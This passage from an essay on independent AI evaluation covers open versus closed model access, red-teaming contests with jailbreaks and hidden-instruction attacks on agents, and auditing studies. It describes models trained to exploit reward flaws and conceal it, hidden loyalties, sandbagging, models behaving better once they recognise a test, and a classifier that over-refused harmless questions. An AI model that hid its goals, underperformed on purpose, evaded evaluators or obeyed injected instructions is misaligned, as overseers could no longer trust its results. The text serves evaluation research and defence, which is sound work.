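The main drawback of all these rules is that open models are less capable than the best closed ones. One 2026 estimate of the gap uses 17 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, nine public and eight private. It sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each one. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's open-weight R1 reached several of the same thresholds about 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025.

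The best open models are an estimated 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones, based on about 110 such measurements. Leaked questions may inflate their scores on the public benchmarks. The gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

These figures mean that the best open models performed about as well on private tests as the best closed models had 8 to 10 months earlier. They don't predict how long open models will take to match today's best closed ones, and the calculation excludes any threshold that no open model has reached.

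The data also have several weaknesses:

- Few benchmarks test every important model. Claude Opus 4.7 judged which measurements to keep despite the missing models, and the human analysts overruled it in some cases.
- The first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky run. Benchmarks usually test more closed models, which gives closed models more chances to be lucky.
- Testers often run open models through outside hosts to keep private questions private. Some hosts serve slightly degraded versions, which would make the gap look larger.
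- Four of the nine public benchmarks rely largely on scores that developers reported themselves or that other people submitted.

A single number also doesn't show where the models are weak. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, found open models very far behind on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. They also handled long inputs less well, but were unexpectedly strong on many other tests. Lambert expects them to struggle more as companies turn to work in law, accounting and healthcare, where training data is harder to get, though there was little evidence on those areas at the time. Both assessments are older than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so they can't show how large the gap is now.

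A delay of this length matters less for a study that takes a year to publish than for a company choosing a product. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 14 months after its release. If an open model had matched it after nine months, researchers would have had about five months to test the two side by side, and could then have continued the work on the open model.

### Which conclusions carry over

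An open model and a closed one may behave differently even when their scores are the same. Whether a finding about a weaker open model also holds for a stronger closed one depends on the specific claim.

Some findings can be established by studying a single model. If Olmo learns from text that a verb must agree with its subject, then text is enough for a language model to learn this. The finding is interesting even if it doesn't transfer to GPT-6.

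A small model's failures are a poor guide to larger models, which may succeed where it fails. ACL Rolling Review's list of common problems in papers includes treating language models of a certain size as if they were language models in general. A small model's successes are a better guide, since a stronger model can usually do what a weaker one can, but there are exceptions. Michaelov and colleagues note that just adding more training text from similar sources can abruptly change a model's performance.

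A comparison of two methods can also reverse from small models to large ones. In Song, Mahowald and Hu's grammar research, testing only small models would have led to the wrong advice about whether to measure a large model's probabilities or ask it questions.

Rates carry over from one model to another less reliably than most other findings. How often a chatbot refuses a request or flatters its user depends heavily on fine-tuning and hidden instructions, which differ between companies even when the underlying models are equally capable. If an open model gives bad medical advice in 7% of conversations, the rate for ChatGPT could be higher or lower.

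Researchers can partly check whether a finding generalises before they claim that it does. They can run the experiment on several sizes of the same open model and see whether the effect holds steady, grows or changes direction. They can then run it once on a closed model and record the date. If the effect is missing there, the generalisation is wrong. A positive result is one piece of evidence for the generalisation, but the next version of the closed model may still behave differently.

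### Trying the rules on hard cases

An open model is a poor substitute for a popular chatbot in a study of how that chatbot persuades its users, because the question is about a product that people already use. Rogers considers independent analysis of commercial systems "strictly necessary" and recommends user studies in particular. A company can patch an embarrassing answer before the paper appears, but refuting a finding about the product's effect on people would take another public user study.

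Baltes and colleagues distinguish two versions of such a study. If researchers observe people using a particular commercial tool, an open baseline is often not feasible, and they should say so and discuss how its absence might affect their conclusions. A controlled experiment should include an open model. This is worth the extra participants if the aim is to explain why the chatbot persuades people, because researchers can change an open model's instructions while keeping its weights fixed, which they can't do with ChatGPT. If the aim is only to find out whether ChatGPT changes people's minds, a second group talking to an open model adds expense and little useful information.

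Researchers may need a closed model to test for dangerous abilities that only the strongest models have. Suppose they want to know whether any model can find and exploit a certain kind of software flaw without help. If every open model fails, they have to use a closed one and can easily justify doing so. But they need to have tried the open models themselves, not just relied on reported scores.

Including open models also lets a laboratory repeat the test on each new open-weight release and notice when one passes. At that point, the ability is available to anyone who can download and run the model, and its developer can't withdraw it. None of the rules in the table would block the original study, unless someone read Crockett's advice about research tools as a ban on studying closed systems.

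The open-first norm is much better justified when a closed model is used only to grade answers. Researchers need the grader as a measuring instrument, not as an object of study, and once the provider retires that model, nobody can mark new answers in the same way. Baltes and colleagues recommend comparing the marks of open and commercial graders and checking a sample against human experts.

The raw percentage of agreement can mislead. Suppose a closed grader and an open one each mark 90% of answers as correct, and their marks match on 86% of answers. Two graders who passed 90% of answers at random would match 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

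κ = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22

On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The usual advice for Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that would have almost the same value here in a large sample, is to discard data below 0.667 and to treat data as reliable only from 0.8. The agreement was only 0.22, so the paper's results could depend on which grader the authors chose.

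High agreement isn't enough either, because graders can share a bias. Baltes and colleagues cite evidence that both people and language models tend to prefer answers with fake references or elaborate formatting, whether or not the answers are correct. The human experts therefore need clear marking rules too. ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers to ask whether authors have validated an automated grader, so this part of the advice has some force in peer review. If an open grader matches the experts about as well as the closed one, there is little reason to use the closed one.

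Finally, a team that can't afford the hardware for a large open model can rent access to one, for example through OpenRouter, which offers many hosts through a single API. The team can be sure which version it is testing only if the host runs the published weights faithfully, and the degraded versions that worry benchmark testers would affect this team too. A sensible precaution is to stay with one named host and repeat a sample of the tests on another. If the results differ, the team can rent a machine for a few hours and run the original weights to find out which host is at fault.

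A smaller open model is the other cheap option. It may be all the team needs for a question about grammar but useless for one about long, difficult tasks, in which case a closed model may be the only one the team can afford. The rules for software engineering allow a closed model if the authors make a convincing case that an open one was impractical, and a plain statement of the costs should also count as an explicit justification. Lack of money is a good reason to choose a closed model, but it doesn't make the results more repeatable.

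## The argument that more outside testers find more faults

A separate reason for developers to let outsiders test their systems is that finding a model's faults may take hundreds of people, whereas one independent laboratory is enough to check a published finding.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a written or implied policy on an AI system's safety, security or other undesirable effects. By this definition, a chatbot has a flaw if someone can get it to explain how to make nerve gas, or if it gives worse medical advice in Swahili than in English.

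The argument for many testers has four premises:

1. Developers miss faults that matter.
2. Outsiders look in places where developers don't.
3. Outsiders can test and report without risking a ban or a lawsuit.
4. Their reports lead to repairs.

The argument holds only if all four conditions are met. Having many testers doesn't help if they only try what the company has already tried, or if nobody acts on their reports.

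### What developers miss

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In the month before, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards. Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on the model. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July.

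So a well-staffed company can miss a fault that other people find within days. It is less clear how much this fault mattered. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models such as GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and the company regards the behaviour as routine defensive work that Fable 5 blocked only as a precaution. Amazon is also an unusual outsider, because it works with Anthropic on cyber defence and its researchers would probably have had access to the model under almost any rule. The case is therefore not good evidence that the general public would have found the fault.

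Whether outsiders look in different places from in-house teams depends on who they are. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, doubt that in-house teams are large or varied enough to represent users worldwide. They list faults that outside researchers found in released models, including weaknesses in less common languages and safety measures that customers could remove through fine-tuning services. Some public exercises have recruited varied testers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes one with the US standards institute NIST that enrolled 457 people, and another, organised from Singapore, that looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages.

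This doesn't prove that the companies' own teams had overlooked what these people found. A company could settle the question by comparing lists, with a method that ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. Suppose the company's team finds 40 faults, outsiders find 30, and 10 faults are on both lists. The outsiders have rediscovered a quarter of the team's faults. If the two groups searched independently, the outsiders' 30 faults should also be about a quarter of the total:

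40 × 30 / 10 = 120

Together the two groups have found 60 faults, which leaves about 60 undiscovered. If both groups mostly found the easy faults, the overlap is misleadingly large and the true total is higher than 120. A company could publish these three numbers without describing any of the faults.

### From six testers to 300

Suppose that each tester has a 1% chance of finding a particular fault. If n testers search independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.99^n, so:

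P(someone finds it) = 1 − 0.99^n

If each tester independently has a 1% chance of finding a fault, six testers have about a 6% chance of finding it, and 300 have about a 95% chance. The gain from adding testers shrinks quickly when they aren't independent or lack the access needed to find the fault.

| Testers | Calculation | Chance that someone finds the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 6, searching independently | 1 − 0.99^6 | 6% |
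| 300, searching independently | 1 − 0.99^300 | 95% |
| 300, with 20 methods between them | 1 − 0.99^20 | 18% |
| 300, of whom 10 have the necessary access | 1 − 0.99^10 | 10% |
| 300, none with the necessary access | 1 − 1^300 | 0% |

The 18% figure applies to testers who have all read the same forums and know only 20 methods. If everyone who uses the same method gets the same result, the crowd is no more effective than 20 independent testers. Automated testing may have this weakness in an extreme form, since a thousand copies of one AI agent are likely to try much the same things.

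The last two rows cover faults that testers who have only a chat page won't find, no matter how many testers there are. One example is a fault that appears only after fine-tuning.

The 1% can also be an average of very different chances of discovery. Suppose any one tester has a 2% chance of finding each fault in half of a model's faults, and these testers cannot find the other half at all. The average is still 1%, but 300 testers will find nearly all of the first half and none of the second, which is about 50% of the faults instead of 95%.

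### What public contests have found

Several contests show roughly how often testers succeed. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two trials of a system that screens a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. The testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past the safeguards on every forbidden question in a set. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a contest run by HackerOne, which manages rewards for reporting security flaws, and Hack The Box, a training company.

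Two larger contests tested AI agents, which carry out tasks such as reading email or writing code on a user's behalf. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers many kinds of rule-breaking by agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) focuses on attacks that hide instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page.

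| Contest | Participants | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, prototype | 183 | Over 3,000 hours in two months | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, public demo, February 2025 | 339 | About 3,700 hours in a week | Four people got past all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak |
| HackerOne and Hack The Box, September 2025 (Bozdemir and colleagues) | 217 | 11 tasks in ten days | About 98% solved the easiest task and 34% the last |
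| Agents, many kinds of violation (*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*) | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million attempts | Over 62,000 successes against 22 models |
| Agents, hidden instructions (Dziemian and colleagues) | 464 | About 272,000 attempts | 8,648 successes against 13 models |

None of the 183 testers broke Anthropic's prototype, but this is limited evidence that it was secure. If each had had an independent 1% chance of breaking it, there would still have been a 16% chance that all of them failed. The prototype also refused too many harmless questions to be practical.

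Anthropic then put an improved version online for a week. For five days nobody got past all eight questions, and then four people did. The company paid them a total of $55,000, or about $15 for each hour participants spent. The contest was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told people when they had succeeded and Anthropic left the filters unchanged throughout.

Four out of 339 is 1.2%, close to the 1% in the calculation above. Six participants picked at random would have included at least one of the four only about 7% of the time. A company would pick its testers more carefully, but it might still overlook the best ones. For example, the top performer on the original platform of Gray Swan, a company that runs red teaming contests, was a lawyer from Melbourne, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

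Having many testers helps little when a fault is easy to find. About a third of the active players solved the last task in the HackerOne contest, and at that rate six independent testers would have a 92% chance of at least one success. The case for opening a model to hundreds of people therefore depends on faults that few testers would find.

The thousands of successful attacks on agents are also not a count of separate faults. Dziemian and colleagues removed only attacks with identical text, so the same weakness could appear hundreds of times in slightly different words. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts until the end, so the testers had not run out of wordings that worked, but they may not have been finding new weaknesses. A few skilled people also had a disproportionate influence on the results.

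According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection AI, Gray Swan ran this contest six times between late 2025 and August 2026. In October it opened a larger one, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. About 15,000 people belong to the company's online community, but probably far fewer could find a difficult fault.

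### Permission to test

The people in these contests were invited to test the models. Someone who tests a commercial model without an invitation may well break the rules, since a policy that bans asking for weapon instructions also bans checking whether the model will provide them. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found such terms at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other companies. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at four developers. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, gave no warning or reason when it repeatedly suspended an artist who had documented its "visual plagiarism problem".

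Outside testers also risk being sued under American law. Companies can sue people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for accessing a computer without authorisation, and under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act for getting around technical protections. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's testing of its model amounted to hacking.

Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has had a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research. But CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that, according to HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. Getting a chatbot to produce racist abuse, for example, may not count as security research in the way that finding and reporting a way into a company's servers does.

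It is hard to say how many people these risks deter. The evidence from Longpre and colleagues comes from informal discussions among researchers and, as they point out, leaves out everyone who decided not to do such work. They noticed that much of the research concentrated on OpenAI's models and on Meta's Llama, which people could run on their own machines without risking an account.

For closed models they propose two separate promises. Under a legal safe harbour, the company agrees not to sue people who test in good faith, report faults promptly, leave other users' data alone and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, it agrees not to penalise these testers' accounts and to reinstate any that it suspends by mistake. Without both promises, a researcher can still lose access halfway through a study or end up in court.

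In 2024 Anthropic and Meta reserved for themselves the decision about what counts as good faith. Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition of a legal safe harbour is that the company is not the only judge of this.

According to a Stanford HAI brief on the proposal, none of the seven developers examined offered comprehensive protection. OpenAI had extended its legal safe harbour to some academic safety research after reading a draft of the proposal. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard legal safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against testers, to exempt them from some restrictive terms and to support them if someone else sues. The exemption might prevent some bans, since testers would no longer be breaking those terms, but the announcement doesn't mention account suspensions. It also doesn't name any companies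 that have adopted the safe harbour.

The large developers mostly give permission through bug bounties, which are programmes that pay for reports of faults:

- OpenAI has a public bounty for safety faults, but excludes jailbreaks from it. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* quotes the company as saying that it handles some of these in private campaigns.
- OpenAI turned its biology bounty into an ongoing private programme in 2026 and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000.
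- Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for jailbreaks that unlock Fable 5's hacking abilities.
- The biggest payments are for conventional security holes. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that OpenAI reserves this sum for exceptional critical findings.

None of this is a general promise not to ban researchers, which is what they need most for a long study of a closed model. Some companies offer legal protection for some research. For other research, testers depend on getting into a programme that covers their subject.

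Companies may worry that criminals will pose as researchers. Legal protection would do little for them, because it depends on what they did, and someone who sells a jailbreak instead of reporting it has broken the conditions. Protecting accounts from suspension is harder, because the company has to decide while suspicious requests are still arriving. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, companies could keep suspending suspicious accounts but offer a transparent appeal. A company could sensibly offer both, since vouching protects work in progress but leaves out people like the Melbourne lawyer, while appeals are open to everyone but interrupt the research.

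No company can give permission for a test that is itself a crime. Possessing sexual images of children can be illegal, even if an image generator made them and the tester only wanted to report the fault. Only governments could protect testers in such cases.

### From a report to a repair

Anthropic's response to the Amazon report shows that repairs can be quick. By the end of June the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. But the government had made the report impossible to ignore, so the case is weak evidence of how a company would handle a report from a student.

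Some evidence suggests improvement over a longer period. Fredrikson recalls that in Gray Swan's first contest, in September 2024, clever testers could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day, and says that models have since become much more robust. Outside reports may have helped, but the companies were also working on their own defences, and Gray Swan makes its money from this kind of testing. Anthropic notes that jailbreaks are generally harder to find and fix than software vulnerabilities. A software patch can remove a bug completely, whereas retraining a filter usually just makes one kind of attack less likely to work.

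The government's reaction may also make companies less willing to invite reports. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that security leaders fear American companies will stop building tools that help defenders find vulnerabilities. A company that has seen a competitor's model go offline for more than two weeks over a single report has a similar reason to limit outside testers' access.

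Even a willing company can receive more reports than it can read. If 300 people each have a 34% chance of finding an easy fault and a 1% chance of finding a rare one, the company should expect about 102 reports of the easy fault and three of the rare one. False reports add to the total. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme. A private scheme for proven testers saves work but also loses some of the breadth that was the reason for inviting the public.

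Fewer reports would be lost if they were sorted better. Developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues that to fix a fault they need to know the model, its version, how the tester accessed the model and where the tester was. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open-ended field.

Anthropic has also drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. Reviewers score how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it requires and how easy it is to obtain. If the technique adds nothing to existing tools, they rate it as harmless and skip the other scores. Reviewers may raise the calculated rating but not lower it, which is useful because a company would often be rating faults in its own product. Duplicate reports can also help with the rating, because if 102 people found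 the same jailbreak independently, an attacker could probably find it too.

### Faults that several companies share

An attack on one company's model often works on another's. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across 21 of 41 scenarios and several families of models. Attacks from the larger agent contest also worked on models that had not taken part. Yet Longpre, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI faults and found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. A tester who wants to warn every company has to find and fill in a separate form for each.

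*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and other colleagues, had proposed a three-part remedy: standard reports with rules of conduct for testers, disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and give legal protection, and shared infrastructure for sending reports to everyone affected. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how such infrastructure could work. A coordination centre would label each report, and organisations would subscribe to the labels that concern them. Meta, for example, would receive every report labelled "Llama 3.3".

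FLARE-AI is a working version of the idea. A tester fills in one form, with six required fields, and chooses which developers, security agencies and databases should receive it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, and several of the organisations consulted have committed to connecting their systems to it. No one has yet measured its effect on the number of reports or the speed of repairs. Each additional recipient could also leak details of an unrepaired fault. To limit that risk, the system doesn't store reports centrally, and the tester decides who gets them.

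The contests also don't warn every developer that may be affected. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the full set only to the British and American government institutes for AI security. A company therefore doesn't learn from the organisers about an attack that worked on a competitor's closed model, even though the same attack might work on its own. Warnings about an open-weight model have to reach the companies that host it as well as its developer, because the developer can repair the next version but not the copies that people have already downloaded.

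## The argument that prompting alone is not enough

Adding testers doesn't help if none of them has the access needed to find a fault. Casper and colleagues argue that testers can't establish some properties of a model from its outputs, however many prompts they send.

One harmful answer proves that a model can give harmful answers, but a million harmless ones don't prove that it can't. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible prompts of just 20 tokens, and testers can only try a tiny fraction of them. Statistics help somewhat with ordinary use. Suppose testers send n prompts chosen at random from those that real users send, and see no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

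(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model answers 30,000 random prompts without a failure, testers can be fairly confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 prompts. A service that answers 100 million prompts a day could still fail almost 10,000 times a day. The calculation doesn't cover attackers, who don't choose prompts at random, or models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

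### What each kind of access adds

Testers who can only prompt a model can run standard question sets, write attacks by hand or let a program try variations and keep the ones that work. With the weights, they can also compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the probability of a forbidden answer. They can then use the gradients to choose changes instead of guessing. This works less well for text than for images, because a word can't change by a small amount. Testers can get around this by altering the model's internal activations directly, which Casper and colleagues call a latent space attack. If a model still behaves well under such an attack, that is stronger evidence of safety than a failed search for bad prompts. But if it misbehaves, there may be no prompt that would have the same effect.

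Casper and colleagues concede that black-box attacks on language models are often competitive, and that some of the best are devised by people. They also note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using an open model, then tried them on the closed ones. Access to one model's weights can therefore partly make up for lacking another's.

Interpretability research uses the weights to study how a model arrives at an answer. Asking the model is a poor substitute because its explanations often don't match the process that produced the answer. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. An auditor limited to prompts can only collect conversations and look for signs of pandering. Access to the model's activations (its internal numbers) would let the auditor train a classifier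 on them to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If no classifier can do it, the model probably has nothing to base the pandering on. A successful classifier is less informative, because a model can contain information without using it.

Fine-tuning shows whether a dangerous ability is missing or only suppressed, because a little more training can bring back a suppressed one.

Auditors can learn things from training records that they can't learn from the weights. Researchers who searched widely used datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. If auditors know that a company used an unrepresentative group of people to rate its model's answers, they can test for biases the group may have passed on to the model. They can also use the company's own test results to see what it has already tested, and its code can save them weeks of finding the right settings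 for fine-tuning.

### Changing a model to find its worst case

The best experimental support for the argument comes from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight "unlearning" methods to try to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tested 65 models, made up of eight versions from each method and one published model. They attacked each with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering attack, which alter a model's activations or weights. The fine-tuning attacks were small, with at most 16 training steps and 128 examples.

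The models then took a multiple-choice biology test, on which guessing scores about 25%. The original Llama model scored 70%. These are the results for the best version from four of the methods:

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
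| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator limited to prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed nearly all of the knowledge, even though most of it could still be recovered. TAR resisted tampering best, but the model it produced scored only 1.2 out of 10 on a test of written answers, compared with 7.8 for the original model.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute supplied another prompt attack that most of the team knew nothing about, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Che and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can give a cautious estimate of how well undiscovered prompt attacks might work.

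The fine-tuning probably raised scores mostly by uncovering knowledge the models already had, although some of it used biology papers and could have taught them new facts. A single training step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods, and 64 examples is very little material from which to learn a subject. The scores in the table also stop at about the original model's level, as expected if the knowledge had been there all along.

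A bigger problem is that a cautious estimate can be much too high. If a company keeps its weights secure and doesn't let customers fine-tune, the recoverable knowledge in the rerouted model may never reach a user. It becomes dangerous if the weights leak, the company starts to sell fine-tuning, or someone finds a much better prompt. All of the models came from one small base model, so the result of 64 out of 65 may not hold for larger ones. *TamperBench* (2026) has since put many such attacks into a common toolkit, which should make it easier to check.

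### Searching for a hidden objective

Che and colleagues knew what they were looking for, but auditors often don't. To test auditors in this position, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three identified the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

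The team that failed was the only one without access to the weights and training data. People usually cite this result in favour of deep access, but it rests on a single team. The game also can't show which kind of access mattered. Marks and colleagues had trained the model partly on documents that described the flaws, so a team could have found them simply by searching the training data.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that prompting missed a model's hidden loyalty to a politician unless the auditors knew which politician to ask about. An automated search of the training data did flag examples of the loyalty. They tested no methods that use the weights, so this too is evidence for the value of training records rather than access to the weights.

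Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which let them repeat the game thousands of times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any of them was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools didn't use the model's internals at all:

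- Giving the model raw text to continue, outside the chat format, raised the success rate to 58.0%.
- Making the model write the user's next message raised it to 53.2%.
- Writing the first words of the model's answer for it raised it to 51.6%.

In each case, a helper model produced many varied attempts. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, so the gain came from the number and variety of attempts. A company that invites more testers gains in much the same way. On the models that were easiest to audit, tools that read or altered the internals raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest models, no tool added more than 2.1 points.

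These results count against the view that deeper access automatically leads to better audits, with two qualifications. First, the agent was often bad at using what it found. For one model that cheated on programming tests, an interpretability tool pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Second, the three best tools are technically black-box, but none is available on an ordinary chat page. A company could let evaluators use them without releasing any weights.

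Human auditors have also struggled with internal methods. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team five models and asked which ones were sandbagging, or hiding their true abilities in tests. After 160 hours of work with transcripts, prompts and probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations), the team had classified one of the five correctly and wrongly accused all three honest models. When the team could also train the models, it classified two correctly, still slightly worse than chance.

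Training on just one correct worked example was enough to fully restore the hidden abilities. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score afterward didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Fine-tuning is therefore better evidence of what a model can do than of whether it was hiding something.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a clean result is weak evidence of how it treats real users, and more tests of the same kind don't help.

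Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real conversations, recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in a test that it recognises. Testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.1 × 5% = 0.5% of tests. If they run ten times as many tests, they will measure the 0.5% more precisely, but they won't get closer to the true rate of 5%.

Current models can often tell test transcripts from real ones. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones and asked which were which. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each closed developer beat that developer's older ones. Because the models were asked directly, the scores don't show how often a model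 considers the question unprompted, or whether it acts on the answer.

A model's answers are a poor guide to whether it has recognised a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. Each had at least one layer where a probe could separate test questions from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that it had recognised a test. The probe's score for a question also barely helped to predict whether the answer would mention a test.

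The probe may partly have picked up differences in style, since people write differently in chats than in benchmarks. Reporting the best layer also makes the result look stronger. Still, only someone with the weights could have run the probe. Heidari and colleagues were also able to study when the distinction appears, because Olmo's intermediate checkpoints are published. They found that it was already present before any chat training, became clearer in the first stage of that training and then stayed about the same.

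The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its activations, they got it to behave during a test as it did with real users. Prompting can't offer this remedy, although the researchers used it on a model they had trained to have the problem. The paper also cites a study in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) therefore treats recognising a test, saying so and acting on it as separate things to measure.

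Evaluators already face this problem. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. Testers can reduce the problem without internal access by making tests more like real use and checking how easily models detect them. But if a model still behaves well, testers can't tell from its outputs alone whether it took the test for a real conversation.

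### What researchers do with the weights

CSET looked at how often research requires access to model weights. Its analysts chose eight families of open-weight models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, and reviewed about 550 papers that named them in the title or abstract, favouring the most cited. They found 258 papers, or 242 without duplicates, that used a model in a way that required its weights. They then reviewed about 200 papers on closed models and found 137 that had used one.

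| Use | Share of the 258 papers | Possible with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for a task or subject | 67% | To a limited extent |
| Examining the model's internals | 27% | To a limited extent |
| Compressing the model | 27% | No |
| Other modifications | 16% | No |
| Continued pretraining on large, general datasets | 8% | No |
| Combining models | 8% | No |
| Testing hardware | 1% | No |

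The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers did several of these things. An eighth use, prompting, doesn't need the weights. All 129 papers on GPT-4 and Claude 3 used prompting, and none fine-tuned either model. The other eight closed-model papers fine-tuned a model through OpenAI's API, but CSET had searched specifically for papers that did this.

CSET left out papers that only prompted an open model, so the table shows what researchers do once they need the weights, not how often they need them. Much of this work is development rather than evaluation, such as compressing a model to fit on a phone. The most relevant papers are the 70 or so in the row on examining internals, plus any that fine-tuned a model to test it rather than improve it. In one of CSET's examples, researchers edited individual layers and found that even small changes could lead to unethical answers on subjects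 such as biotechnology. None of the eight families came with its training data, so the study provides no evidence on what training records add.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service for its closed models accepted at most 512 megabytes of data, after OpenAI halved the limit during CSET's study. The service offered a few settings and reported only basic measures of training progress, so researchers couldn't see what had changed inside the model. CSET notes that some researchers may prefer closed models when they only need prompting.

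Even a limited service can support a serious test. In one paper, researchers without access to GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights fine-tuned it through the API on a handful of examples and weakened its refusal of harmful requests. Fine-tuning it on a harmless dataset of more than 50,000 examples also weakened its refusals, which they hadn't intended.

Nearly 90% of the open-model papers had an author at a university or other educational institution, and half had one at a company. Almost two thirds had an author in the United States, and 38% had one in China. Universities publish more than companies do, which probably explains much of their lead. The sample includes no models released after April 2024, so it doesn't show what people do with the larger open-weight models released since.

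### Access for evaluators and access for everyone

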